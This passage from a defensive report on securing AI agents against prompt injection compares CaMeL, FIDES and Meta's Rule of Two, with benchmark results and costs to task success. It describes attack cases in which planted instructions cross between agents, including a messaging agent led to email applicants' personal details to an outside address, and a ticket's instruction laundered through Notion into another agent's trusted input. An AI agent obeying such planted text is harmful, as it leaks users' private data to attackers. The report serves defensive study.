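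AssetOpsBench is a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinator assigns work to four specialists. On 112 AssetOpsBench tasks without attacks, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most failures occurred because CaMeL writes its plan before it reads the data. An ordinary agent that finds a second problem in a ticket can decide to look that up too, but CaMeL can only follow steps already in its plan. Stronger models write plans that cover more possibilities, which probably explains why they lose less performance with CaMeL.

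CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter when *ToolFence* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo. An employee might not notice the delay in an overnight job, but would in a live customer chat.

### FIDES: letting the agent decide as it goes

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but lets the agent choose one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan first. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the planning model only a placeholder. The planning model can pass the placeholder to another tool or have an isolated model without tools process the text.

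The planning model can also request the text itself. Once it does, FIDES treats the model's decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as bank transfers. A second policy checks that everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it. In the GitHub example, that policy would block the post, much as CaMeL does.

FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. For example, the isolated model could be allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a ticket describes a bug. The answer may be wrong, but it is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planning model use it to choose the next step.

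Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the feature for short answers. They found that 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. The benchmark had counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. They also excluded attacks that changed only the wording of a text without redirecting the agent or exposing confidential data, so a ticket could still produce a misleading summary.

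The protection greatly reduced task completion. Without attacks, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments, while FIDES completed 50%. The 8-point gain that Costa and colleagues emphasise is over a basic agent under the same kind of policy checks, which completed 42%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, that gain grew to 16 points.

A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. The policy forbids this because a planted instruction would arrive the same way. To allow these tasks, someone would have to vouch for the file or approve the payment.

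### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025), which doesn't use labels, allows an agent at most two of three abilities within one session: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for example with human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes, such as deleting files, that don't send data anywhere.

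The support agent has all three abilities because it reads tickets, searches Notion and posts to GitHub. To comply, the company could run one session that reads the ticket and posts to GitHub without access to Notion. A second session could search Notion on the employee's instructions without seeing the ticket. The employee would have to carry information between the sessions herself.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests restricting an ability as a less drastic option than removing it. For example, an agent could send only to approved recipients, or read mail only from trusted senders, a restriction ChatGPT's enterprise settings already allow. The Forum considers such limits helpful for higher-risk work but notes that they make the agent less useful.

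The rule still permits some harmful combinations. For example, an agent that reads tickets and posts to the company's Slack but can't access private data has only two of the abilities, yet it could post an attacker's phishing link, as in Lasso's second scenario.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | The plan comes from the user's request alone | Untrusted text can't lead to consequential actions | At most two risky abilities per session |
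| Attacks that succeeded | 0.2% on average, against 12.9% unprotected | None, against 152 unprotected | No benchmark score, since it is a design rule |
| Lost task success | 21.6 points on AssetOpsBench | 34 points on AgentDojo | Depends on which ability the agent gives up |

The losses for CaMeL and FIDES come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which design is better.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

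In MultiAgentDojo, the attacks that still worked against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In their clearest demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A second agent read the applicant database, and a third sent messages. All three agents ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as the model.

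The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly handled it as data and kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, its plan included an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent and any tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes that agents can pass tool results to one another, and companies usually connect agents for that purpose.

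Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each agent-to-agent request into two parts. The first contains instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it came from a tool. The second carries the data and its labels, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the contents. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. On AssetOpsBench, task success fell by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

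*CaMeLoT* adds rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. This could catch a forbidden sequence before the agent is partway through it. But both extensions need the company to control the software that runs the agents, and neither can keep labels on text that leaves that software.

### Losing labels inside another company's service

Suppose the support agent runs CaMeL and saves a summary of the malicious ticket as a Notion page. The policy allows this because only staff can read the page. The agent's interpreter labels some of the text as coming from a stranger, but Notion saves the page without that label. The next day, a coding agent from another vendor searches Notion for open bugs and finds the page. If its vendor treats the company's Notion as a trusted source, the coding agent will treat the stranger's instruction as trusted text.

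Ordinary software can remove the same information. If a company copies support emails into Jira, a coding agent may see no sign that an outsider wrote the ticket. The Rule of Two has a similar gap, because an agent barred from reading tickets might read another agent's notes on them.

In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) write that an agent connecting MCP with A2A, Google's protocol for delegating tasks between agents, has to reconcile two different ideas of what to trust. They propose an architecture that combines information-flow tracking with other controls. They calculate that it would cover 91% of the threats they list, compared with at most 34% for any existing defence they reviewed, but the 91% figure is theoretical and not a test result.

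Attaching a label to a tool's result is fairly easy. Costa and colleagues put their labels in a metadata field beside the data, and an MCP server could do something similar. But for a label to reach the second agent through Notion, Notion would have to store it with the page and return it later, and the second agent's vendor would have to understand and enforce it.

The second agent would also need a rule for whose labels to accept, since a malicious server could mark its own text as trusted. It could accept a warning label from anyone but a "trusted" label only from a service its company has approved. Labels are harder to maintain when people edit or copy text. If an employee copies one paragraph from the ticket summary into a planning document, Notion would have to label that paragraph separately or mark the whole document as untrusted.

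Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that information should never become more trusted just because it passes from one agent to another. They leave open how to enforce this for agents that share memory or communicate without a common coordinator. Agents from different vendors that interact only through Notion or Slack present much the same problem.

Until services carry such labels, a company can treat everything an agent reads from a shared service as untrusted unless it can verify the author. For email, mail servers can help by authenticating the sender's address. In a document store, the company could distrust any page that an agent has edited. Both rules would miss hostile text that an employee pasted in, and stricter rules would block more legitimate work.

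### Asking a person before data crosses services

When a policy blocks an action that may be legitimate, the agent can ask its user to confirm it. Only the employee knows whether she wanted a public GitHub issue. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

Approval prompts work only if people read them carefully, which becomes harder as the prompts become more frequent. If an employee's agent handles 300 tickets a day and moves data between services twice per ticket, asking her to approve every transfer would produce 600 prompts a day. At ten seconds each, they would take her 100 minutes. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, she would see one about every 17 working days, among thousands of harmless ones. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", and the Forum says that prompts people click through can create an "illusion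 of oversight". Neither source provides measurements of how often people catch malicious requests.

With labels, the company could prompt the employee only when data would reach someone who isn't already allowed to read it. If that applied to 2% of the agent's actions, she would get 12 prompts a day and could spend longer on each. A prompt would be more useful than a general warning if it named the Notion pages that supplied the text and stated that anyone on the internet could read the issue. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that OpenAI added "Elevated Risk" labels in February 2026 to warn users before potentially dangerous actions.

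Attackers have misled people through approval prompts, so a click on "approve" doesn't prove that the user understood the action. An agent working overnight with no one there to answer must wait until morning or act without approval, and several agents working in parallel can produce more requests than one person can judge. It is safer to block actions the company would never want, such as posting customer passwords publicly, than to ask a user to approve them.
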